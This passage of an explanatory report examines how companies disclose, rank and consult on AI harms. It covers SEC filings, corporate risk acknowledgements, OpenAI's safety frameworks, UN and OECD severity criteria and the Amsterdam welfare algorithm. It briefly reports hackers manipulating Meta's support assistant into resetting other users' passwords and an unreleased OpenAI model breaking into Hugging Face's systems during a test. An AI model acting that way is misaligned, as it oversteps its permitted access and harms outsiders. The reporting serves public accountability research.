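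Amazon, by contrast, had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents. In December 2018 a machine in one of its New Jersey warehouses punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital, one in critical condition. Amazon named no harm from AI in the annual reports immediately before and after the accident. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that single incidents are too small to be material at a company of that size, particularly where AI is not the main business.

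Companies rarely tell investors about an incident, even after it has happened. Of the 845 incidents that companies had warned of and continued to warn of, 45 per cent led to no change in the wording and another 44 per cent led only to edits that added nothing about the risk. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent. In April 2026, for example, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. In a quarterly report at the end of that month, Meta changed "may introduce" vulnerabilities to "have introduced" and added users of AI agents to those it described as at risk, but it did not mention the break-ins. Describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors, and the SEC has settled such charges with Facebook, among others, but companies do not necessarily break the law by leaving an incident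 out.

Some companies did change their systems after an incident, which Allmendinger and colleagues attribute to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise, a robotaxi company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Disclosure was not the obvious cause of such changes, but Allmendinger and colleagues think it may help less directly, because a risk that appears in a company's filings may also enter its internal risk management. To fill the gap, they want impact materiality or public authorities that make these harms costly for companies.

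### Where the woman's case would fall

The SEC study's coding rules put sexual deepfakes of individuals under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". Companies failed to disclose this type of harm for 42 per cent of incidents, a much lower rate than for harms to society. But the category is so broad that a warning about fake investment adverts would count as a match for a sexual deepfake incident, so readers cannot tell from this figure how many companies warned of sexual images.

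The comparison also left out most incidents of deliberate misuse. They make up 43 per cent of all 9,001 incidents but only 8 per cent of the 1,901 that the researchers could match, so about one misuse incident in 25 remained. In 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse cases, the records name no company or other organisation that supplied or used the system. The same problem of tracing an image to its generator already lowered the woman's case in the risk register, and it also makes her case less visible to researchers.

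The sample also leaves out private companies, which matters a good deal for AI because the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X follow OpenAI among the private firms, so most of Grok's images presumably fall outside the comparison. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76 per cent of the matched incidents, so the overall percentages are a poor guide to a typical company. The databases also rely on news coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries, and they miss harms that journalists overlooked. Companies are probably no more likely to have disclosed those harms.

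### What the largest companies acknowledge

SEC filings are written for investors, so companies might say more about people in other documents, such as sustainability reports or statements of AI principles. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked at these as well. They collected 539 public documents, mostly in January and February 2026, from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model marked passages that acknowledged any of the same 24 risk types, and human reviewers made the final decision for each company. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it did nothing about it.

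Even by this low standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. An estimated 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of about eight points either way. The top 100 most often acknowledged discrimination (41 per cent), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35 per cent) and fraud and scams (29 per cent). Sexual imagery again falls under fraud and scams, so at most 29 per cent could have mentioned it. None of the 100 acknowledged that AI might concentrate power or destroy a shared sense of reality. Voluntary documents therefore have much the same gap as the SEC filings. The two studies are not fully independent, however, because they use the same list of risks and cover many of the same companies.

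Saeri and colleagues then compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk. The number of companies that acknowledged a risk was not clearly related to how severe the experts thought it was. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts thought their sector was vulnerable to it. Each extra point of vulnerability on a five-point scale raised the chance by 7.4 percentage points. But companies were no more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts considered them responsible for addressing it.

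The experts rated a sector as vulnerable if AI could badly harm its own people, operations and assets. Responsibility depended partly on how much a company causes the harm. Under these definitions, the contrast means that companies tended to acknowledge harm they might suffer, but not harm they might cause. The evidence is fairly weak, because the experts rated vulnerability for whole sectors and the result for responsibility is only that no pattern was visible.

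Thirteen of the top 100 companies develop general-purpose AI models. Eleven of them (85 per cent) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15 per cent) acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users. Victims of discrimination can sue under existing law, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of documents may also contribute, because the researchers excluded model cards, the technical reports that accompany individual models, where a developer might discuss misalignment. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which both write about misalignment at length, because neither was a listed company. The 15 per cent figure therefore applies only to the corporate documents of listed developers.

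The study also found that 71 of the top 100 companies described some measure against AI risks, more than the 68 that acknowledged any such risks. The companies rarely said which risk a measure was meant to reduce, so an outsider who reads that a company has an ethics board or human oversight cannot tell whether either would have helped the woman in the photograph.

### Severe harm in OpenAI's safety frameworks

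Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. Developers address these in safety frameworks, where they identify the capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, set out how they will test for them, and make release depend on safeguards. Unlike a list of corporate risks, a safety framework starts from deaths and damage in the outside world and applies whether or not anyone would sue.

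OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs them during development. OpenAI took ideas for its criteria from Meta's framework, and its reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble those in Anthropic's policy.

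The framework is still in use, though it is about to change. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier it had said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so harm to outsiders can attract OpenAI's attention well before thousands of people die. The break-in was alarming probably because of what it revealed about the capabilities of OpenAI's models.

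OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". It tracks a capability most closely only if the risk meets five criteria. Suppose the developer of the image generator applied these criteria to the woman's case.

| OpenAI's criterion | A sexual image of one non-user |
|---|---|
| Plausible: one can identify how the capability would lead to severe harm | The path to grave harm for her is obvious, but it stops short of "severe" in OpenAI's sense |
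| Measurable: tests can track the potential for harm | Met. Testers can count how often the model produces such images on request |
| Severe: the thresholds above | Not met |
| Net new: impossible at this scale, at this cost or for these people with the tools of 2021 | Arguable. Cruder tools existed, but newer ones need less skill |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Met. She feels the harm at once, and nobody can recall every copy |

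Her case isn't severe enough to meet the definition, however badly the image affects her life. It is less clear whether thousands of such cases together would meet it. The definition does not require a single event, and if 5,000 women each suffered a grave psychological injury, one could argue that the generator had gravely injured thousands of people. But OpenAI does not explain what "grave injury" means, and its choice to track weapons and cyberattacks suggests that it has in mind mass casualties from a common cause. In any case, image generation isn't among its tracked capabilities.

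OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to satisfy new laws in California and the EU, sets a lower bar. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to at least roughly $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than in the older framework. The woman's case still falls outside it, because nobody has died and she has lost no property on that scale. The single-incident condition also makes it harder to add her case to those of other women, because different users made the images on different days.

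The newer framework currently addresses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Loss of control includes a model acting on its own in a way that would be extortion if a human did it, and extortion can have a single victim. If a model, unprompted, made a sexual image of a woman and blackmailed her with it, that would at least fall under loss of control. The same blackmail by a man using the model would not fit any of the four categories, although the woman would be in much the same position.

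### The reason for a high bar, and what lies below it

OpenAI says it sets the bar high so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". This is a good reason for a separate process. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no complaints, court cases or share-price falls for a risk team to learn from, and as OpenAI notes, a company may need strong safeguards against harms that nobody has yet experienced. If the same team also had to handle every abusive image, those cases could easily crowd out work on biological weapons. Strict measures such as halting development would also be hard to justify for every harm a model can do to somebody.

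None of this is a reason to do less about graver everyday harms, and OpenAI does not claim otherwise. It says its wider safety measures address many harms below the threshold. It commits to more above the threshold, where it publishes the capability levels that trigger safeguards and promises not to release a model until the safeguards are good enough. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider making an exception and releasing a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The woman's case falls below the threshold, so it depends on other policies.

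Terms of service are one of these. OpenAI removed some risks from the framework when revising it in 2025, and Fortune reports that the company planned to address them by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its terms and by monitoring use after release. This treats the harm as a breach of contract by the user. It can be effective, since a developer that detects abuse can close the account and prevent more of it. But the woman in the photograph has no contract with the developer, so she ordinarily can't use the terms to make the developer enforce them.

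Manipulation of public opinion returned a year later in the framework OpenAI wrote for the new laws. OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for an influence campaign, whose effects depend on who runs it and who believes it, but much less so for sexual images of real people, because testers can upload photographs of consenting adults, ask the generator to undress them, and learn before release how often it complies.

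OpenAI's incident response plan comes closest to covering the affected person. It has a broad scope and lists several ways the company might learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, employees, regulators, the press and reporting forms. The forms are listed under "end-user feedback", though hopefully they also accept reports from people who have never used the product. OpenAI then decides whether a report counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. It does not publish its severity scale in the framework, so an outsider cannot tell whether severe harm to one person would rank high or low.

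## Ranking harms by their severity for the person

A company usually finds more harms than it can address at once, so it must choose which to address first. Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles, it should start with the harms that are most severe for people or that could not be undone if it waited. Specialists call this priority salience. The term is central to the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework, a human rights reporting guide from Shift and Mazars. Shift's *What are salient human rights issues?* defines salient issues as the rights at risk of the most severe harm through a company's activities and business relationships.

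Principle 24 only sets the order in which a company addresses harms. International law has no hierarchy of human rights, and the company still has to address the milder harms after the worst ones. A low rank matters more in reporting. According to the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Statement of salient issues*, salience is a cut-off point, and the company's report concentrates on the issues above it. Readers may therefore learn little about a harm just below the cut-off.

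### Scale, scope and irremediability

The United Nations bases severity on "scale, scope and irremediable character" in its commentary on Principle 14. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide the United Nations prepared with Ruggie, explains each term. Scale is the gravity of the harm. Scope is the number of people who suffer it, including those it reaches only later, as pollution can. Irremediability means any limit on restoring people to a position at least as good as the one they were in before. Money counts only as far as it can restore them. It can undo a wrong charge through a refund, but it can't remove a sexual image from strangers' phones.

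A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone, though grave or widespread harms are often also hard to undo. Delay can make a harm harder to undo. The United Nations gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers, who are harder to reinstate once they have had to move away to find other jobs. The woman in the photograph has less time than they do, because people can copy the image for as long as it stays up.

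The OECD uses the same three criteria in its 2026 guidance on AI, adds likelihood, and illustrates all four.

| Factor | The OECD's AI examples |
|---|---|
| Scale | A system that determines the length of criminal sentences; explicit images of a person for harassment and blackmail; tracking a group's movements and habits in order to act against it |
| Scope | Data centres that use too much water where local supplies are at risk; biased recommendations that cost thousands of families their welfare payments |
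| Irremediability | A chatbot that recommends self-harm, or harm to others, to a user |
| Likelihood | Numerous reports of people misusing similar systems; 20 per cent of a chatbot's users report that it shares violent content |

Several of these examples would fit more than one row. Nobody can give back years spent in prison under a wrong sentence, for instance, so that harm is irremediable as well as grave. The evidence for the two examples of likelihood also differs in quality. The 20 per cent is a measured rate, at least among users who answered, whereas reports about similar systems suggest that misuse is foreseeable but don't show how often it will happen.

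### The dispute over likelihood

Conventional risk assessment weighs probability and severity equally. For human rights, the United Nations calls severity "the predominant factor". A low probability cannot by itself justify giving a severe harm lower priority, although likelihood may help to set the order in some circumstances. Whether a company may delay prevention depends above all on whether anyone could remedy the harm afterwards.

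The OECD instead describes the significance of a harm as "a function of its likelihood and severity". Suppose an AI system poses one risk that is unlikely but very severe and another that is likely but milder. The OECD expects the developer to show that it is monitoring both and can respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time", whereas the United Nations would ordinarily put the severe one first.

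The two positions are compatible in principle, because significance can depend on both severity and likelihood without being their product. A company that ranks harms by severity and uses likelihood only to break ties follows both. But a company that multiplies severity by likelihood can also claim to follow the OECD, and it will depart from the UN guide whenever a low likelihood moves a severe harm down the list.

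A good argument for giving likelihood more weight is that putting severity strictly first would have a company spend its whole budget on a one-in-a-billion chance of a death while thousands of families were almost certain to lose their benefits. The counterargument is that likelihood is usually the easiest number to understate, and the company estimating it is the one that would pay for prevention. An error in that estimate also matters more if nobody can undo the harm.

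A sensible compromise is to sort harms into a few broad levels of severity and rank them by likelihood within each level. This fits the word "predominant" better than a strict tie-break does. With three levels, many harms tie, so likelihood affects much of the ranking, whereas it hardly matters if severity is scored to one decimal place and ties are rare. The Reporting Framework also counts only harms with "some likelihood" of occurring, which should exclude the one-in-a-billion case if the company reads the phrase sensibly.

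### Three harms, ranked twice

Suppose one company runs an image generator, a system that advises a welfare office, and a chatbot that sometimes gets film release dates wrong. The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst.

| | Sexual images of non-users | Wrongly stopped welfare payments | Trivial errors shown to millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Scope | 2 | 4 | 5 |
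| Irremediability | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Average severity | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Likelihood | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Average severity × likelihood | 16 | 7.3 | 11.7 |

If the company multiplies severity by likelihood, the images rank first and the film dates second, so it would correct the dates before it looked at families who had lost the money they live on. If it ranks by severity first, the images stay at the top and the welfare payments move ahead of the film dates.

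Likelihood only partly explains the odd result. If the company multiplies the three severity scores instead of averaging them, it gets 50, 48 and 5. Multiplying these by likelihood gives 200, 96 and 25, so the errors come last even though likelihood still counts. Neither calculation is well justified, because the scores are ordinal. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the ranking can depend on which arithmetic the company uses.

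The UN texts also give a reason not to average the scores. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* confirms that one criterion is enough to make a harm severe, so a low score on one should not cancel a high score on another. But if only the highest score counted, the film dates would score 5 because of their scope and tie with the sexual images.

The company can solve this by first deciding which harms belong on the list. The United Nations defines an adverse human rights impact as one that removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy their rights. A wrong film date does neither, so it stays off the list however many people see it. The company could then rank the remaining harms by scale, moving a harm up for wide scope or irremediability but never down for narrow scope.

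### How scores go wrong

A company can easily misjudge the scope of a harm if it thinks only of its users. BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, used five-level scales for all four factors in a human rights assessment of Lantern, a child-safety programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group. The middle level for scope is a "majority of users and/or persons affected". Suppose a risk team reads this as a share of users, and a generator with 10 million users produces sexual images of 5,000 women, many of whom don't use it. The women equal 0.05 per cent of the user count, which would put the harm at the bottom of the scale. If the generator grows to 100 million users, the figure falls to 0.005 per cent, and the harm looks smaller even though the same 5,000 women are affected.

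The UN criterion avoids this by counting people. Past incidents give a further reason not to count only users. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found that members of the public were harmed in 39 per cent of them and users in 35 per cent, with some overlap between the two groups. "The public" means people harmed during ordinary civic activities that they cannot avoid, such as walking down the street or crossing a border.

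Averaging can also hide the worst-off people within a single harm. Suppose a fault in the welfare system affects 10,000 families. For 9,900 of them, the money arrives a day late, which scores 1 for scale. The other 100 lose their homes, which scores 5. The average is 1.04, so the register would show a minor nuisance. Listing the late payments and the evictions as separate entries would put the evictions near the top. The United Nations asks companies to pay particular attention to vulnerable and marginalised groups, who may suffer the most severe harm and lose more from a delay.

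Likelihood is often a guess, particularly for a new system with no record of use. Even an older system's record is incomplete, since some women never find out that someone has made an image of them. In the example above, raising the likelihood of stopped welfare payments from 2 to 4 would double the product to 14.7 and move them ahead of the trivial errors, so a guess can determine which group of people the company helps first.

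Some scales count likelihood twice. On BSR's gravity scale, a harm at the fourth level "may result in" death or an irreversible loss of physical or mental capacities, while a harm at the fifth is "certain to result in" them. A possible death therefore scores lower than a certain one for both gravity and likelihood. BSR describes its criteria as directional and reliant on professional judgement, which is more honest than implying numerical precision.

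The company may also assume that its countermeasures work. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes likelihood depend on both the factors that raise a risk and the effectiveness of the measures against it. This is reasonable if someone has measured that effectiveness. In the risk register at the start, a prompt filter lowered the likelihood of sexual images from 4 to 2. Here the same assumption would halve their product to 8 and rank them below the film dates, even though no one had shown that the filter stops a determined user. Ranking by severity first would keep them at the top, as would scoring gross risk, the risk before countermeasures, which French courts require in a vigilance plan.

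### Rights without a common unit

A wrongful arrest is hard to compare with a leaked medical record. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the European Commission, when assessing the Act's effects, thought it impossible to quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least in money. The paper favours an ordinal ranking combined with a coarse scale. This may be enough for due diligence, which only requires a company to decide which harms come first. But it doesn't show how much worse one harm is than another, so a company can't use it to trade them off.

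Deaths and property damage are easier to count, and some proposals for frontier AI rely on these counts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests graded scales with bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths. If such a scale were used alone, the cases of the woman in the photograph, the evicted families and the film dates would all fall in the lowest band. The paper acknowledges that measuring quality of life instead of lives lost could lead to very different judgements about which risks people will accept.

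With either kind of scale, the company still does the scoring. The OECD tries to limit the company's freedom by asking for a credible process, targets with deadlines, and published criteria and reasons. But a company can follow a careful process and still misjudge a harm. The United Nations gives the example of damage to unfarmed land that belongs to an indigenous community. The company may see a minor property loss that it can settle with money or other land, while for the community the land is part of its culture and beliefs. Consulting the community on priorities may be the only way for the company to learn this.

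### Testing models against the UN criteria

The scores discussed so far describe a company's whole business, but Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, apply the UN criteria to the output of individual models. In their method, evaluators first choose a task in which a model could affect people's rights, then design measures of scale, scope and likelihood, and finally interpret the results for each right at stake.

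They tried it on news headlines that five models wrote using 12 differently worded instructions. The headlines were for articles from 14 outlets about Donald Trump's false claim in a September 2024 debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers also tried Grok, but its output was rarely coherent enough to use.

The researchers examined two rights, access to information and freedom of thought. For access to information, scale depended on whether a headline called the claim false, only cast doubt on it, or left it uncorrected. Likelihood was the share of headlines in each group. For scope, they counted how often the uncorrected headlines named Haitians, immigrants or migrants, since such headlines would hurt these people most.

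Overall, 53.3 per cent of the headlines corrected the claim explicitly, 28.2 per cent did so implicitly and 18.5 per cent did not correct it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the claim uncorrected least often, in 13.8 per cent of its headlines, and Llama 4 Maverick most often, in 24.8 per cent. But 72.8 per cent of Claude's uncorrected headlines mentioned ethnicity, the highest rate of the five models, while GPT-4o had the lowest, at 51.9 per cent. Raman and colleagues conclude that Claude reduces the scale and likelihood of harm but increases its scope.

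That conclusion needs care because the 72.8 per cent applies only to Claude's failures, and a measure of scope can mislead if it leaves out how often the harm occurs. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 10 per cent of all Claude's headlines both left the claim uncorrected and mentioned ethnicity. Llama's figure must be at least 12.9 per cent, even if its uncorrected headlines mentioned ethnicity no more often than GPT-4o's. A Haitian reader would therefore see fewer such headlines from Claude than from Llama.

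The measurements are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 120 headlines by hand and agreed well, but the keyword method that labelled the full set matched their labels only 79 per cent of the time. The gap between Claude and Llama may therefore be larger or smaller than the reported 11 percentage points. The study also covers only one American news story, in English, and developers have since replaced all five models.

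Raman and colleagues left irremediability out of the measurements because it depends on who uses the model and how. An editor can correct a bad headline before publication, but someone who sees it on social media may never see a correction. They judged this factor after taking the measurements and thought the scope for remedy was limited. The same approach would suit the image generator. Testers can measure how often it undresses people and whether it does so more readily to women, but whether anyone can withdraw the images depends on where users post them.

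The final ratings also depend heavily on judgement. Raman and colleagues rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, although the models significantly amplified a headline's political slant in only 3.0 per cent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 per cent. The researchers seem to have given more weight to ethnicity, which all five models mentioned more often than the original headlines did. Another team could choose "medium" based on the same figures. Raman and colleagues say that metrics alone do not establish a human rights risk, and they warn that companies could use the framework for public relations.

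*AI Harmonics* (2025) uses past incidents instead of tests. It ranks groups of affected people by how severe the harm to them could be, and counts how often each kind of AI harm affects each group. It then measures how concentrated each kind of harm is by combining the ranking and counts in a version of the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show income inequality. The method needs only the order of severity, so it avoids assigning a value to anyone's rights. But it assigns severity by group rather than by particular harm. If the women depicted by an image generator formed one group, a mildly embarrassing picture and an explicit one would start with the same severity rank.

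### Experts, lay raters and the people at risk

The severity ratings in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came from the 272 experts whose judgements Saeri and colleagues compared with company documents. For each risk, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years, under two scenarios. This is better than asking for a single score, which can hide a small chance of a terrible outcome. The scale covered intangible harm to rights, democracy and wellbeing as well as physical and financial damage. To take part, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Having been harmed by an AI system did not count as a qualification, though some of the experts may have been.

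Researchers sometimes measure other people's ratings against expert opinion. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) measured how closely the safety ratings of different demographic groups followed the severity ratings that experts had given under written guidelines. Latinx raters followed the expert ratings least closely for sexual content, and East Asian raters did so for violent content. Men and women did not differ significantly. Low agreement may mean that a group pays less attention to severity, or that it has a different and equally defensible view of what is severe. A comparison with experts can't distinguish the two.

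*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared how different groups of lay raters judged AI-generated images. Raters scored how harmful an image was to them personally and to others. The paper reports the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Groups compared | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
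| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z higher than Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The gaps between the groups are small, so opinions must vary far more within each group than between them. The gaps are even smaller when people rate harm to others, which is what a risk team normally does. A man on the team may judge harm to strangers much as a woman would and still underestimate how she would feel if the image were of her.

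*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) found that perceptions of privacy harms also differ across demographic groups, possibly because of history and personal experience. It suggests that a university could prioritize the harms that matter most to the students it mainly serves. That would help the majority, but students from smaller groups would need some protection against always having their concerns ranked last.

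Combining everyone's ratings into one label can have the same effect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites an experiment in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did, and argues that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed. If seven of ten raters call an image mild and three call it severe, the majority label is "mild", even if those three are the only raters who resemble the people in such images. Keeping both scores would at least show the risk team a disagreement to look into. Demographic group is only a rough substitute for experience, since most women who rate an image for a study have never found a sexual picture of themselves online.

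## Involving the people who may be harmed

A company can use strangers' severity ratings to judge roughly how bad a sexual image is, but not how the image affects the woman in it. Due diligence therefore also requires companies to talk to the people at risk. Under Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company should assess its human rights risks through "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups", to the extent appropriate for its size and the nature and context of its work.

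In its 2026 guidance on AI, the OECD says that meaningful engagement is two-way, in good faith and responsive to what people say. The company should give people who may be affected timely, truthful and complete information, and hear their views before making major decisions that may affect them. It should start with those it is most likely to affect and make special efforts to reach the most vulnerable. Where appropriate, these people should help to identify the harms, not just comment on the company's list.

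A company can hold many meetings and still fail to meet these conditions. Suppose the developer of the image generator invites women's groups to comment on a new editing mode a week before launch, when it has already sold the advertising. The groups may improve the wording of the report form, but the developer has already made the main decision. If the developer also withholds how often its filter fails in tests, the groups can't judge the risk they are commenting on.

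Managers who don't consult workers can miss the harm a decision could do. The UN interpretive guide gives the example of new factory shift hours, which may make sense to managers but create problems for women with childcare duties or clash with some workers' religious practices. People may also hesitate to speak openly to a company because of language, culture, gender or its power over them. Where they distrust the company, the UN suggests that a neutral person run the first meetings. It advises against leaving engagement entirely to outside experts, because the company would never really understand the people it affects.

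The OECD again points to commercial benefits, such as finding overlooked customers, but these come mostly from talking to users and buyers, not to people like the woman in the photograph.

### Stakeholder maps and the people missing from them

Companies often decide whom to consult by mapping their stakeholders. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that sorts stakeholders by three attributes. Power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants, legitimacy is how rightful a claim is under a society's norms, and urgency is how pressing and critical the claim is. The scheme calls the resulting priority "salience", a term that has a different meaning in due diligence.

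Suppose an advertiser threatens to leave the image generator's platform by Friday. The advertiser has power, a legitimate interest and an urgent demand. The woman has a legitimate claim but little power, and if she hasn't found the image yet, she isn't demanding anything. The scheme would rank her below the advertiser, even though she is the one harmed. A careful team could count the urgency of the harm itself, which grows each time the image is copied, but the scheme doesn't require this.

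Hopkins and colleagues drop legitimacy from their analysis of AI supply chains, the networks of firms that provide models, data and tools. They reason that these networks are too new to have settled ways of establishing who has a rightful claim. They want to explain who can obtain redress, and power is plainly relevant to that. But a company that used only power and urgency to decide whom to consult would ignore legitimacy, the only attribute on which the woman scores well.

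Surveys of AI developers suggest that commercial importance shapes who has a say. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Typical users took part in 58 per cent of cases. Thirty-two per cent of practitioners said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11 per cent had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28 and 4 per cent. So at most about a third of those who reported effects on non-users had involved any. Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected their system to affect it, although a sample this small could hide a modest difference.

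Fifty-eight per cent of respondents gave understanding stakeholders' needs as a reason for involving them, while 11 per cent wanted to give agency to the people affected. During a consultation, one interviewee had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about the risk to the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

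The sample isn't representative of the industry. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and the interviewees were volunteers who seemed to favour engagement. Companies whose staff care less about engagement may well do less of it.

### From finding people to answering them

The first step is to find out whom the system affects, which is often harder for AI than for a factory or a mine. People who live next to a mine know it is there, but a welfare applicant with a high risk score may notice only that the money is late. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of recruitment for participatory AI, notes that practitioners report difficulty in reaching and engaging some affected communities. A welfare office has a list of applicants and could invite some at random. The developer of an image generator has no list of the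 women its users will depict, so it would have to start with past complaints, helplines and groups that support victims of image abuse.

General-purpose models add another difficulty, because their developers don't know all the ways customers will use them. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) proposes involving people at the level of a particular domain or application, where it is clearer who has a stake and what could go wrong. This suits a welfare office that builds on someone else's model, since the office can consult its own applicants. It works less well when a private individual uses the model to make sexual images of someone, because no other organisation is involved that could consult potential victims, so the developer has to do it.

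Next, the company has to choose representatives, and it can easily choose people who are easier to reach than those who may be harmed. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used an algorithm to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline about them. The county said it had made community engagement a priority and held six meetings on the project. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined 22 documents on this system and two others. They found that Allegheny's "external stakeholders" were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions the scored families as participants.

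Experts and intermediaries, such as judges, may know a lot about families, but their interests differ from those of the families. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that records who contributed what and what came of it, and identifies experts and intermediaries as such. A reader could then see when a judge had spoken about the families but none of the families had taken part.

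Representatives also need information they can use. Amsterdam managed this fairly well with Smart Check, an algorithm for picking out welfare applications that might need investigation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the project team explained the algorithm's purpose, data, variables and bias tests to the city's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare. The council deliberated before giving formal advice. A private developer may object that such details are trade secrets. The OECD accepts confidentiality as a legitimate limit but still expects a good-faith effort, and it suggests letting some stakeholders take part in tests or review them.

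The company's records determine what its managers will later see. Pandey and Saxena argue that official records tend to keep the comments that are easy to process and lose the ones that challenge a system's existence, a problem they call the "legibility trap". Allegheny's public account gives the number of meetings but not what people said in them. A separate evaluation records a discussion of whether the tool would collect new data about families. Other researchers had found that affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign of risk, but Pandey and Saxena found no official document that discussed this objection.

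A form with boxes for "accuracy", "privacy" and "usability" would leave no place for someone to say that the image generator shouldn't edit photographs of real people at all. Pandey and Saxena want public agencies to publish dissent, including demands not to deploy a system. A company could do the same by keeping people's own words and adding a box for "do not build this".

The last step is for the company to report back on what it changed and why it rejected the other suggestions. Governments often skip this step too. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States handled public comments on AI policy. All three acknowledged the comments, and Colombia said they had improved its final draft, but the study concludes that none really changed its policies in response. The US and Colombia did not document how officials had dealt with the comments.

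Fast release cycles leave little time for each step. Amsterdam's council took about six months from the first presentation to its formal advice. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would release several versions in that time. It can't repeat the full consultation for each one, but it could keep a standing panel informed and agree in advance which changes require a new consultation. These should include the addition of a mode for sexual content and any drop in the filter's test performance.

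### Whether participation changes decisions

Amsterdam is a useful test because the city took participation seriously, yet in March 2022 the council it consulted advised stopping the welfare algorithm project. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the council thought the algorithm affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The team dropped age and some other variables in response to the council's feedback, but the city carried on with the project.

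Two months after the advice, the city's own statistical test showed that the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Removing suspicious variables had not been enough to prevent this. Engagement and testing therefore complement each other. The council questioned whether the city should score applicants at all, which a bias test can't settle, and the test measured a disparity that council members had no way to see.

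The city reweighted the training data and ran a pilot from April to August 2023. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the algorithm seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false alarms, although the bias analysis was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center, however, reports that the city found it neither fair nor effective. In November 2023 the responsible alderman stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the city council later agreed. The Participation Council got the outcome it wanted about 20 months after asking for it, but others made the decision. The city discontinued the Participation Council as of 2024.

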